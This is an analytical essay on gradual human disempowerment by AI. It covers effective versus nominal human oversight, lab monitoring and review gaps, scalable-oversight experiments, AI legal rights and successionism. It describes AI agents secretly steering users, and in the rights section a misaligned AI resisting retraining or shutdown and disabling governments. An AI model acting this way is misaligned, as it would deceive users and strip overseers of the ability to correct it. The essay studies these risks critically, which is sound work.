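AI advice could also protect people. If developers solve alignment, so that each system faithfully serves its user, a voter could ask whether humanity is losing control and get an honest answer. People would then have better advisers than any earlier society had in a slow crisis.

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, argues that people would lose power even so, because they would voluntarily give AI more and more of it. Suppose the owner of a small firm asks her AI whether to keep her staff. It replies that replacing them will save the firm, but that people will lose influence if every firm does the same. She believes both claims and replaces the staff, because keeping them would bankrupt her without changing what other firms do. A dictator's aligned AI would warn him about threats to his own power rather than to the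 public's.

Warnings help when people can act on them together. Governments responded to warnings about the ozone layer with a treaty in 1987, and production of the chemicals responsible collapsed. They have had equally clear warnings about climate change since about 1990, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half. The ozone treaty was easier because few companies made the chemicals and substitutes were affordable. AI resembles the ozone case because it has few leading developers, but it resembles the climate case because everyone would give up a lot by stopping. Aligned AI might help rivals draft agreements and check that others keep them, but the rivals would still have to want an agreement.

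### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI will rapidly replace people. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, which can go only as fast as people and organisations change. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work as well as replace the steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades and organisations to keep people in charge, partly because uncontrolled systems would be bad for business.

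They also predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues do not refute this, since people can change their minds about a policy or give a few pence to charity without acting against their interests. But the results make it less safe to assume that AI cannot become much more persuasive than skilled people.

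Employment figures in late 2026 were compatible with slow adoption of AI. Slow adoption is a weaker objection to gradual disempowerment than to a sudden seizure of power, because gradual disempowerment doesn't have to happen quickly. A forty-year delay would give people time to change their laws, but it would also make each step look too small to resist. Adoption may not have to wait for old firms to reorganise, since new firms can build around AI from the start and take the old firms' customers.

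A halt in AI progress would be a more serious obstacle than slow adoption. *Why do we need social singularity?* identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption that gradual scenarios share. If AI stopped improving while people were still better at important parts of many roles, institutions would continue to need people. As of December 2026, there was no sign of such a halt.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to be directing and checking AI systems. If they are right, people would keep roles in most institutions, and their power would depend on whether they could actually find and stop mistakes.

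## When human oversight is effective and when it is a formality

A loan officer who signs an AI system's recommendations may be controlling the system or just lending it her name, and the signature looks the same in both cases. She has effective control over a loan only if five conditions hold:

- Authority: the bank lets her change the decision and does not punish her for it.
- Information: she can see the facts that matter.
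- Competence: she can judge what those facts mean.
- Time: she can reach a judgement before the decision takes effect.
- Reversal: she, or someone she can call on, can undo the decision if it proves wrong.

### One loan, with the conditions removed

Suppose a bakery applies for a $60,000 loan to replace its ovens, and the AI recommends refusing it because sales fell by a third in the spring. The loan officer reads the accounts, remembers that roadworks closed the street in those months, and approves the loan.

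A bank can take away a loan officer's authority without forbidding her to overrule the AI. It might demand a two-page justification whenever she departs from a recommendation and nothing when she follows it, and blame her for a bad loan only if she had overruled the AI. She could still approve a loan the AI advised against, but she would be foolish to do so often.

If she lacks information, she sees only a score of 540 and the word "refuse", and doesn't learn about the roadworks. The AI may also decide which cases reach her. Jadad gives the example of a chief risk officer who supervises a compliance system that largely determines which cases anyone investigates. That officer could judge every case they receive well and still have no control over the cases the system leaves out.

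A banker might have the whole file and still be unable to use it, because she joined the bank after AI took over the analysis of accounts and never learned to read them. Better AI threatens the overseer's competence more directly than it threatens any other condition for effective oversight. A recommendation based on a pattern across ten million borrowers may be right for reasons no banker could reconstruct.

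Time is easier to measure. An officer with 200 applications in an eight-hour day has two minutes and 24 seconds for each.

Being able to reverse a decision can partly make up for having little time to review it. If the bank refuses the bakery by mistake, it can invite the owner back next week, so it can check some refusals afterwards. Nobody can reverse a military strike, so the other four conditions have to hold before it happens. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, citing intelligence officers, that reviewers had spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed by an AI system called Lavender, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers believed that the system was wrong about 10% of the time. At those rates, a reviewer could approve 180 targets an hour, about 18 of them mistaken. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examined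 targets independently. If the report is right, the reviewers had authority but very little else that effective oversight requires.

Human oversight becomes a formality if even one of the five conditions is missing. If each condition held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in about 59% of cases.

### What human review costs

Suppose a task takes people 100 hours, five of which are review. AI then does the other 95 hours' work s times faster, while people keep the review. The task now takes 5 + 95/s hours, so the overall speed-up is

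100 / (5 + 95/s)

This can never exceed 20, however fast the AI becomes. A rival that gives the review to AI as well has no such ceiling.

| Human review kept | AI works 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 6.9 times faster overall | 17 times | 20 times |
| 1 hour | 9.2 times | 50 times | 91 times |
| None | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers with many processors in 1967. The last column is troubling because each further hour of review a firm cuts speeds up the task by a larger factor than the hour before. Cutting the review from five hours to one makes the task about four and a half times faster, and cutting the final hour makes it 11 times faster again.

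There are already signs of this pressure. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, quotes Anthropic's observation that sessions with its Claude models spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. In the example above, the human share of the time would reach 80% once the AI worked 76 times faster than people.

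The ceiling applies to the speed of a single task. A bank can hire more officers and review many loans at once, which costs money but delays nobody. Review slows research more, because the result of one experiment often decides what the next should be, so the next experiment has to wait for the reviewer. A firm can also review only a sample. Checking one task in ten reduces the average review to half an hour and raises the ceiling on average speed to 200, but leaves the other nine tasks unchecked.

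The quality of decisions also matters to the firm, not just their speed. A bank gains nothing by making bad loans faster, so human review can pay for itself where mistakes are expensive and reviewers find them.

### How reviewers behave

Lawmakers have often not asked whether human reviewers do find mistakes. Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Others stress that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, or call for their involvement to be "meaningful". Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies require. Officials often cannot tell good advice from bad, and explaining how the algorithm works does not reliably help.

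Green also argues that the policies can do harm. An agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who makes the final decision, then blame that person when something goes wrong. He would require agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they use the algorithm.

Most of Green's evidence concerns people judging individual cases with the help of fairly simple algorithms, so it does not show that other arrangements would fail. Later experiments suggest that it matters when people see the AI's advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Ujué Agudo and colleagues asked participants to judge defendants with the help of a supposed AI. Wrong advice made participants less accurate, particularly when they saw it before forming their own view.

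Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) that people who did a simulated medical task with help from a biased AI kept making its mistakes after they stopped using it.

People at the top of organisations rarely see raw cases. They choose between options that somebody else has prepared, and Pistillo and colleagues note that they tend to approve what they are offered. They cite a trial in which AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and the people using them chose that option 86% of the time. How worrying that is depends on how often people would have chosen the same option unaided. But an adviser who drafts three options also influences the decision by excluding all the others, and a percentage like this would not measure that influence.

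A reviewer who approves 1,000 recommendations out of 1,000 may be careless, or the recommendations may all have been sound. Pistillo and colleagues propose telling the two apart by planting flawed proposals and counting how many the reviewers reject. American airports already do something similar by showing images of fictitious weapons on the screens of staff who X-ray luggage. Such tests will probably overstate how careful reviewers usually are, since people who suspect a test pay more attention.

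### Whether people can control what they cannot understand

Better habits and more time would not help a reviewer with a decision that no human could understand. According to one argument, people can control a system only if they can notice when it does something they do not want, which requires understanding what it is doing and what will follow. A superintelligent AI would do things that no person could understand, so by this argument no person could control it.

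The mathematician Norbert Wiener made a more modest version of the argument in 1960. He granted that people might eventually understand anything a machine did, but argued that their criticism would come too late to be useful if understanding took longer than the machine took to act. Pistillo and colleagues quote a similar warning from OpenAI that careless automation of AI research could leave people unable to oversee "research processes they no longer understand".

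The second step is doubtful. A taxi passenger who knows nothing about engines still controls where the taxi goes, because she can see where it is and tell the driver to stop. She needs to understand the result well enough to judge it, which takes much less knowledge than understanding how the car produces it.

Checking a result is often easier than producing it, most clearly in mathematics. OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person reading full-time would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read all the text the agents generated. Nobody has to read it, because a computer program can check every step of the finished proof. People only need to check that it proves the theorem they meant.

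Few decisions have a checker like that. A finance minister may wait ten years to learn whether a tax reform has worked, and even then economists may disagree. Even where checking is easy, there can be too much work for people to check. If checking takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do the work, an AI system that does 1,000 hours' worth of human work a day needs 12 or 13 full-time checkers, and one that does a hundred times as much needs more than 1,200.

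People could use weaker AI systems, which they have better grounds to trust, to help them check stronger ones. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested one form of help, debate, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two AI models argued for different answers to a question about a story that the human judge had not read. The judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without a debate. However, the judges could rely on quotations that software had matched to the story, and many real disputes lack evidence this reliable.

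In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues studied how oversight is affected by a widening gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They had AI models of different strengths play four games in which an overseer tries to keep another system in check, then used the results to estimate how well a chain of overseers would do, with each one checking a somewhat stronger system. They rated ability as chess players do, on a scale where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in 11. Across a gap of that size, they estimated that oversight would succeed 52% of the time in debates but only 10% of the time when the overseer had to find a flaw planted in computer code. The estimates for the other two games were 14% and 9%, and success rates fell further as the overseen system became stronger. Games are a rough guide to real institutions,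 but these success rates are low, and superintelligence might open a much wider gap.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, thinks AI monitoring can help people stay in control if well-aligned systems stay ahead of misaligned ones. But according to *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also believes that the present course leads quickly to a loss of control, and that a better one would need a cap on the rate of progress, which he does not know how to set. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that the companies have no real plan. That criticism seems harsh on the research, which has produced useful methods, but it is fair about the missing cap.

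Boards and ministers already direct experts who know far more than they do, which suggests that control doesn't require equal knowledge, but how they do it matters. According to a public inquiry, 30 to 35 more babies died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, an English hospital, between 1991 and 1995 than would have died at a typical unit. The managers lacked the expertise to judge an operation. An anaesthetist with that expertise collected figures he could compare with other hospitals' results and raised the alarm, but the operations continued for years.

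Non-experts' control of experts depends on having other experts of similar ability to check the work, outcomes that outsiders can count, and mistakes that accumulate slowly enough for somebody to act. With superintelligent AI, the other expert would have to be another AI, and the people in charge would need a reason to trust it. As the gap in ability grows, people's effective control narrows towards the decisions whose results they can test or undo, even if their formal authority stays the same.

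### Research inside AI companies

AI companies are the first large organisations to depend on workers that act much faster than their supervisors. Pistillo and colleagues use "handoff" to mean a company delegating its research to AI agents until no person directs, performs, reviews or authorises it. (This differs from a handover, which concerns the direction of a whole society.) The companies expect to complete handoff in 2027 or 2028.

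Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a general request while people supervised, corrected and approved its work. People were still involved in every category the company measured.

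The figures come from about 15,000 tasks sampled from internal records, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site. Claude investigated how staff and AI had done the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. Anthropic thus used Claude to measure Claude's role, which is a reason to distrust the exact percentage but hardly enough to explain away a rise from 1% to 26%.

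Of the five conditions, authority has held up best. Pistillo and colleagues conclude from public sources that people still set the broad direction of research and make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model. They also describe an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and the only meaningful job left for a person was choosing the direction.

Reviewers have much less information. Monitoring software at Anthropic flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of them. The software flags only one or two records in every thousand, so these reviewers see roughly one record in every one to two million. Staff also see some of the work they request, so people see a larger share of the agents' work than that. But the safety reviewers, like Jadad's risk officer, depend on software to choose what they see. Competence is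 also a concern, since companies have reported that teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

Even when monitoring works, people may not act in time. In one case OpenAI disclosed, software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. At their usual rate, Anthropic's reviewers would need 100 weeks to get through a sudden burst of 5,000 flags, although they would presumably work faster in an emergency.

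METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times, and that it guessed AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

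People were still doing work that mattered. If working hours were the only limit on research, it could double in speed even with people doing half of the original work. The estimate is better evidence of where research is heading than of any loss of control so far.

Outsiders cannot closely examine AI R&D at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR had information but no authority to change anything at the company, and the legislators who have that authority lack the information.

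People can keep the power to stop at a threshold without knowing when they have reached it, and even Anthropic's own thresholds have been hard to judge. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra judged from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had crossed an early-warning threshold at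 the time.

The companies could test their own oversight by planting flawed work and seeing whether staff catch it. Apollo Research has run such tests on the monitoring software at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published tests of the human reviewers who are supposed to catch what the software misses.

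## What place people could have beside superintelligent AI

People might live beside superintelligent systems in several ways, even if they could check only a small part of what those systems did. Some of these arrangements would leave people with real power, others only with comfort. Some writers would accept a future with no people in it.

| Arrangement | What people do | Who decides | What it needs to last |
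|---|---|---|---|
| People direct AI agents | Choose aims and give orders | People, as far as they can follow the work | Companies led by people can compete with companies led by AI |
| People merge with machines | Think with AI as part of their own minds | The combined person | The biological part is worth the delay it causes |
| People are dependents | Whatever they enjoy | AI systems | The strongest AI systems go on caring about people |
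| People and AI are separate parties under one law | Trade with AI systems | Each party, over its own property | Each side gains more from trade than from attack |
| AI replaces people | Nothing | AI systems | No human cooperation |

An arrangement that everybody likes can still disappear if people can gain money or military strength by abandoning it. So it matters whether each arrangement could survive competition, as well as whether people would enjoy it.

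### People directing many AI agents

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser on AI, argued in an October 2026 lecture at Harvard against the industry's "silent consensus", his term for the belief that machines will inevitably replace people as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his alternative, in which people use AI to extend their own abilities and each becomes "a man expanded". In *The Silent Consensus*, a published version of the lecture, Ball (2026) stresses that these are his own views and not necessarily OpenAI's. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, similarly hopes that billions of AI systems will work for eight billion people, instead of one or two systems running everything.

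A furniture maker might run a company of 200 AI agents that design chairs, buy timber and answer customers. She would do little of the work but would decide what the company was for. But if each agent needed one decision from her every hour, she would have 18 seconds to make each one. She could appoint an AI manager to make most of the decisions, but she would then know only what the manager told her. A rival whose AI manager never had to wait for its owner would be faster still.

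Ball thinks believers in the silent consensus have overestimated how fast AI displaces people. He argues that five or ten years ago they would have expected systems like today's to cause far more unemployment than they have. That is a fair criticism of their forecasts, but it doesn't address where displacement ends. He also concedes that if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window".

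Comparing companies run by people using AI with companies run by AI alone would be a better test of whether human roles disappear than measuring unemployment. A furniture maker, for example, would stay in charge of her company for as long as it did at least as well with her as without her. As in chess, her contribution would probably shrink as the AI's remaining weaknesses disappeared. Her role would be safer in decisions where nobody competes with her, such as how to furnish her own house or what she wants her town to look like. People might therefore go on directing AI as consumers and residents long after they had stopped directing it as managers.

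Mowshowitz is more pessimistic. He thinks the proposed alternatives to letting AI take charge are either worse or too unstable to last, and the only exception he knows of is not building superintelligence.

### Merging with machines

If directing AI from outside is too slow, people could try to make it part of themselves. Elon Musk co-founded Neuralink in 2016 to connect brains to computers. Mowshowitz quotes an Axios report that Musk backs such technology as a way for people to keep an advantage.

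Merging with AI is attractive because a merged person would not have to supervise a separate system, any more than people supervise their own memories. Each improvement in AI would make her more capable instead of giving her a stronger rival. People already accept small steps in this direction. Hundreds of thousands have cochlear implants, which turn sound into signals for the hearing nerve, and few of them think of the implant as something separate that decides what they hear.

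The main objection is that the biological part would become the slow part. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), estimated that human senses take in about a billion bits a second, but that people think and act at only about ten. They found similar rates in typing, speaking and playing video games. They expect a brain implant to make little difference, because the limit is how fast people think rather than how fast they move their fingers.

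If a human brain merged with an AI, the brain would limit the merged mind's speed, just as human review limits a firm's. If the brain had to do 1% of the work of each decision, the merged mind could be at most 100 times faster than the brain alone.

The roboticist Hans Moravec saw this problem early, though he welcomed the change. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992) he compared a human mind among artificial ones to someone plodding in a diving suit among dolphins. He expected people to replace one part of themselves after another to keep up. In *Mind Children* (1988) he had described how a robot surgeon might do this. The surgeon simulates a thin layer of the patient's brain on a computer, lets the conscious patient check that nothing feels different, then removes the layer and goes on to the next.

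Each step of the operation seems harmless, but at the end the patient has no brain left. People who think a person is a pattern of thought and memory would say the patient had survived, while those who think a person is a particular living creature would say she had died and left a copy. Competition would push people to have the operation before anyone had settled whether patients survive it.

A more modest merger with AI could last longer. An implant that helped a voter understand a tax reform would be useful even if she still thought a million times more slowly than the AI that designed it. But whoever could update the implant could also influence her judgement, so she might become less independent even as she understood more.

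### Well-kept dependents

Musk has long suggested that superintelligence would make people "like pet Labradors". Parekh reports that Musk feared this in 2015 and had accepted it by 2026. Founders of AI companies often mention a more flattering version from Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent AI "Minds" run a rich civilisation and people live well in their care.

People who depended on superintelligent AI could live much like pets. A Labrador may well be more comfortable than a wolf, but its owner decides where it lives, whether it breeds and when to have it put down. People would be better off than dogs in some ways, since they could talk to each other, make local laws and complain. But in *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) finds it hard to see what democracy would mean for people who no longer decided where their civilisation was going. For example, they could vote on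 a new park but not on whether the machines should build another million data centres.

#### Purpose without usefulness

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) examines what people would do all day. He distinguishes a world in which nobody needs to work for money from one in which almost no effort is useful. In the first, people could still exercise to stay healthy, shop for their homes and bring up their children. In the second, a drug would keep them fit, an AI would know their tastes better than they do, and a robot might be the better parent.

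Even then, Bostrom finds several things that could make life worth living. People could feel intense pleasure, have rich experiences of art and nature, and do things for their own sake. They could also give themselves artificial purposes, as players do in a game. The philosopher Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A woman who wants to climb a mountain on foot can't have a helicopter do it for her. Other people's wishes create purposes too. If a bride wants her father to give a speech at her wedding, a machine's speech wouldn't fulfill that wish, even if it were better than his.

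Artificial purposes can be fragile, however. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) describes a friend with no experience of speedrunning Pokémon Blue (trying to finish the game as fast as possible) who uses Claude to improve a computer-assisted run and has a world record after a couple of days of prompting. People who had spent years on such a record might well feel that the pursuit had lost its point. Chess players dealt with a similar problem by banning computer help during games. Dependents would need similar rules for many activities, and would have to want to follow them.

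Evidence on how people fare without work is mixed. After the textile factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that loans from the village library fell by about half, even though people had far more time to read. But the villagers had also lost their income and had expected to work all their lives. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) found that big winners in Swedish lotteries remained more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, though most of them kept working. Poverty and shame may therefore explain much of the harm unemployment does, but neither study covered a society in which no one was needed.

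Self-respect may be harder to preserve than purpose. An adult whose trustee pays every bill and makes every important decision could be busy and happy but still feel treated like a child. To avoid that, he would need to make some decisions himself that the trustee could not overrule. AI systems could promise to leave people such decisions, but if the systems held all the force, people could not make them keep the promise.

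#### Whether the care would last

*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, an online essay, argues that superintelligent AI's goodwill towards people would probably run out. It assumes that the first superintelligent systems are fairly kind and protect the Earth, but that nobody has fully solved alignment and no single authority is in charge. Digital minds can copy and change themselves quickly, so natural selection would favour those that take the most resources. They also think so fast that a few decades could bring thousands of years' worth of social change. The essay's very uncertain guess is that most biological people would die or die out within about 10 to 80 years.

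A large AI civilisation would give up very little by sparing people. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. If the only advantage of ruthless systems were that extra sunlight, and this made them multiply faster by the same fraction, they would need about ten billion generations to grow from 1% of all systems to half.

The danger is greater at the start, when AI companies still want the same land, water and power stations as everyone else. It is also greater if ruthlessness is an advantage in many kinds of dealings, because systems that take from anyone who cannot resist would then spread through their success elsewhere and take from people too. Even if treating people kindly takes few resources, somebody powerful must still want to do it. The essay accepts that kind systems could cooperate to stop the ruthless ones, but they would have to do so while they were still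 stronger.

### Separate parties under shared law

Trade could give AI systems a reason to keep the peace even if they did not care about people. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues for this reason that advanced AI systems should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Companies already have these rights, so the proposal does not depend on AI being conscious.

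The argument concerns AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can plan strategically, and are moderately powerful, so that each side can threaten the other. People can switch off a weak system, while a very powerful one might be able to overcome humanity whatever the law said.

Under present law, an AI system belongs to the company that made it. If only 40% of the system's goals match the company's, the company would prefer one that matches 80%, so it has good reason to delete or retrain the system. The system can predict this and has a reason to resist. It also has a reason to disable police and governments, because they would support the owner. Salib and Goldstein represent the choices with these illustrative payoffs, where a human "attack" includes shutting the AI down or retraining it.

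| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI is peaceful, people get 5,000 by attacking it and 3,000 by leaving it alone. If the AI attacks, they get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by leaving it alone. Either way, people do better by attacking, and the AI faces the same payoffs. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have gotten 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leads to a worse result for both.

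#### Why trade might change the outcome

Threatening the AI with punishment would not help much, because it already expects deletion. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be shut down would not help much either, because people could not convincingly promise to respect it as AI became more capable, and every gain it gave the AI would be a loss to people. A treaty in which both sides promised never to attack would also fail, since a successful attack would leave nobody to enforce it.

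Small contracts are different, because courts can enforce them one at a time. People might give an AI computing time for its own projects in return for a cure for a cancer. Both sides would gain from each deal, and would lose all future deals if they fought. The AI would need property rights to keep what it earned, and the right to sue anyone who took it. Once it owned property, fines could deter it from fraud or violence.

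Suppose future trade adds 3,000 to each side's payoff from peace, and any attack ends that trade. Peace is then worth 6,000, more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking first, so peace is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to be peaceful. If trade added 11,000, a chance above 10% would be enough. If it added less than 2,000, attacking would be best whatever the other side did.

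AI rights could make peace possible, but people and AI systems would still need some trust in each other. Salib and Goldstein point out that countries that depend on each other's trade seem less likely to fight. Yet Germany was one of Britain's largest trading partners in 1913, and the two countries were at war a year later.

The value of trade between people and AI is also likely to fall as AI improves. Salib and Goldstein argue that comparative advantage could keep human work valuable to AI systems long after they surpass people at everything. But the gain from trade may be tiny once a machine can do a year of someone's work for a few dollars. People would still have land and power stations to sell, but a stronger party could take these without paying. The argument is therefore more convincing for the years around the arrival of superintelligence than for the centuries after it.

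#### Responsibility and the off-switch

On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). He added that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight.

Suppose a company sets up an AI as a legal person with $10,000 of its own and lets it run a chemical plant. If the plant poisons a town, the company blames the AI, which cannot pay for the damage. Legislators could prevent this by keeping the company liable as well, or by making the AI carry insurance. The Pope's objection is therefore decisive against rights that let AI replace people as the responsible party, but weaker against rights that make AI responsible alongside people. His demand for human oversight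 of the use of force is compatible with letting an AI own a bank account.

A system with rights might also be harder to stop. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AI inalienable ownership of its weights (the stored numbers that determine how it behaves) and of the computing power it needs to exist. If no court could override that ownership, people would have no lawful way to shut down a dangerous system.

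*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) finds no conflict in existing law between AI rights and an off-switch, because the law already balances one person's rights against another's and requires fair procedures. Police, for example, can arrest a dangerous person first and justify it to a judge afterwards. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that engineers can take an AI offline temporarily without permanently harming it, so an emergency shutdown followed by a hearing is easier to justify than locking up an innocent person. The hearing would have to be a real one, because if officials could keep any system switched off for as long as they liked, AI systems would have the same reason to attack as before.

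Salib and Goldstein think AI systems probably do not need political rights such as the vote. Withholding those rights would leave people in control of legislatures, but companies influence laws without voting, through lobbying and the jobs they offer. AI systems that owned a large share of the economy could do the same, so people could lose much of their social power even if they and the AI systems kept every contract.

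### Successionism and its critics

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Supporters of a handover, by contrast, want AI to be in charge for people's benefit. Moravec regarded intelligent machines as humanity's children, and in *Robot* (1999) he advised people to give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by trial and reward, quoted Moravec in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*. Sutton argued that succession was inevitable, that people should prepare for it instead of resisting, and that they had no good reason to want greater beings kept subservient.

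The best-known image comes from Musk, who in 2014 hoped that humanity was not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing left to do. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that on 5 October 2026 Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Many readers took this as approval of human replacement, though the post did not say what should happen to people.

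In Arena's *The Silicon Man*, Ginevra Lily Davis argues that building superintelligence could be the meaning of human life. In her view, it meets demands that secular answers usually fail to meet: it matters on a cosmic scale, it is personal because AI learns from what ordinary people have written, and it could be good because greater minds may discover a meaning in the universe that people cannot.

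Davis compares this purpose with that of a finch's beak, which exists to crack nuts even though nobody designed it. Finches have such beaks because earlier finches that could crack nuts survived. The comparison undermines her argument, because no human ancestor survived by building superintelligence, so building it cannot explain why people exist in the way that cracking nuts explains the beak. Even if people had an evolutionary purpose, they would not be obliged to follow it. Evolution shaped people to have children, but those who choose not to are not making a mistake.

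#### Whether greater ability gives a right to lead

Successionists often assume that the more capable party should lead. Stewart rejects this view but accepts that resisting AI can seem like holding back the next stage of a natural process.

Even if Sutton is right that AI will inevitably take over from humans, that would not show that it should. His prediction is also doubtful. The physicists at Los Alamos understood the atomic bomb far better than President Truman, but he had the authority to decide whether to use it. A superintelligent AI might gain power much more easily than those physicists could, but it would need more than intelligence, such as control of machines or people willing to obey it.

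Moravec's comparison of AI to children has a similar weakness. Parents usually hope their children will outdo them and run the world one day. But they do not think a more talented daughter has the right to evict them, and they keep their votes and homes when she grows up.

Torres objects that almost nobody has agreed to be replaced, and estimates that about 8.3 billion of the world's 8.3 billion people do not want AI to take over. The figure is rhetorical, but the objection does not depend on its accuracy, because people who welcome their own replacement can speak only for themselves.

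#### Whether what matters could continue without people

The successionists' case also depends on the successors' lives being worth something. If AI systems feel nothing, they could fill the galaxy with machinery with nobody there to enjoy it. The online essay about human extinction points out that competition would preserve strategic thought, because AI systems need it to defeat their rivals, but might not preserve consciousness. A calculator multiplies without the experience a person has when multiplying. Nobody yet knows whether more advanced thinking needs experience, and a mistake about this would be impossible to correct once people were gone.

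According to the essay, the economist Robin Hanson answers such fears by asking whether his critics oppose all change. Our descendants will be strange to us with or without AI, and preventing every undesirable successor would take an enormously powerful authority that might also prevent good ones. This is a reasonable warning against trying to keep the future like the present. But people who change over generations still make choices along the way, which they couldn't do if machines eliminated them.

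If AI successors were conscious, wise and happier than any human, their lives would have value, and preferring humans merely because they are human could be a kind of prejudice. That would not entitle anyone to get rid of the people already alive, just as a couple may not kill their neighbours to make room for happier ones. The successors would not need the room anyway, since leaving the Earth to people would mean giving up only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light.

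## The dispute over handing control to AI on purpose

Handoverists want people to survive and live well, and think that letting benevolent AI systems govern may be the best way to achieve this. They differ from successionists, who would accept a world without people. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended handover in *Against Against Handover* in October 2026. By early December, leading figures at Anthropic and OpenAI had denied wanting a handover, and critics were arguing about whether to believe them.

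### Government as a service

Alexander treats government as a service. People need courts, roads and protection from crime and invasion, and they already let machines take over services they perform better. If an AI had proved benevolent and more capable than any politician, people could let it govern for the same reason they let software balance a power grid. In Parekh's summary, people would still put their own interests first, but aligned AI systems in control might serve those interests best.

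An older essay by Alexander, *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), helps explain why he might want AI to do more than give advice. He imagines a lake shared by a thousand competing fish farms. Each farm earns $1,000 a month, and its waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if all of them pollute, nobody makes any money. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every farm uses one, each earns $700. But an owner who switches off his filter earns $999, while the others drop to $699 and are tempted to copy him. Alexander concluded that competition would gradually destroy everything people value unless they could "install a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values".

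National governments already solve the fish farmers' problem by fining polluters. No government has authority over the countries that compete in weapons or AI, so the case for handing control to AI is strongest for them. Even so, the farmers only need someone to enforce the rule about filters, not to run their farms.

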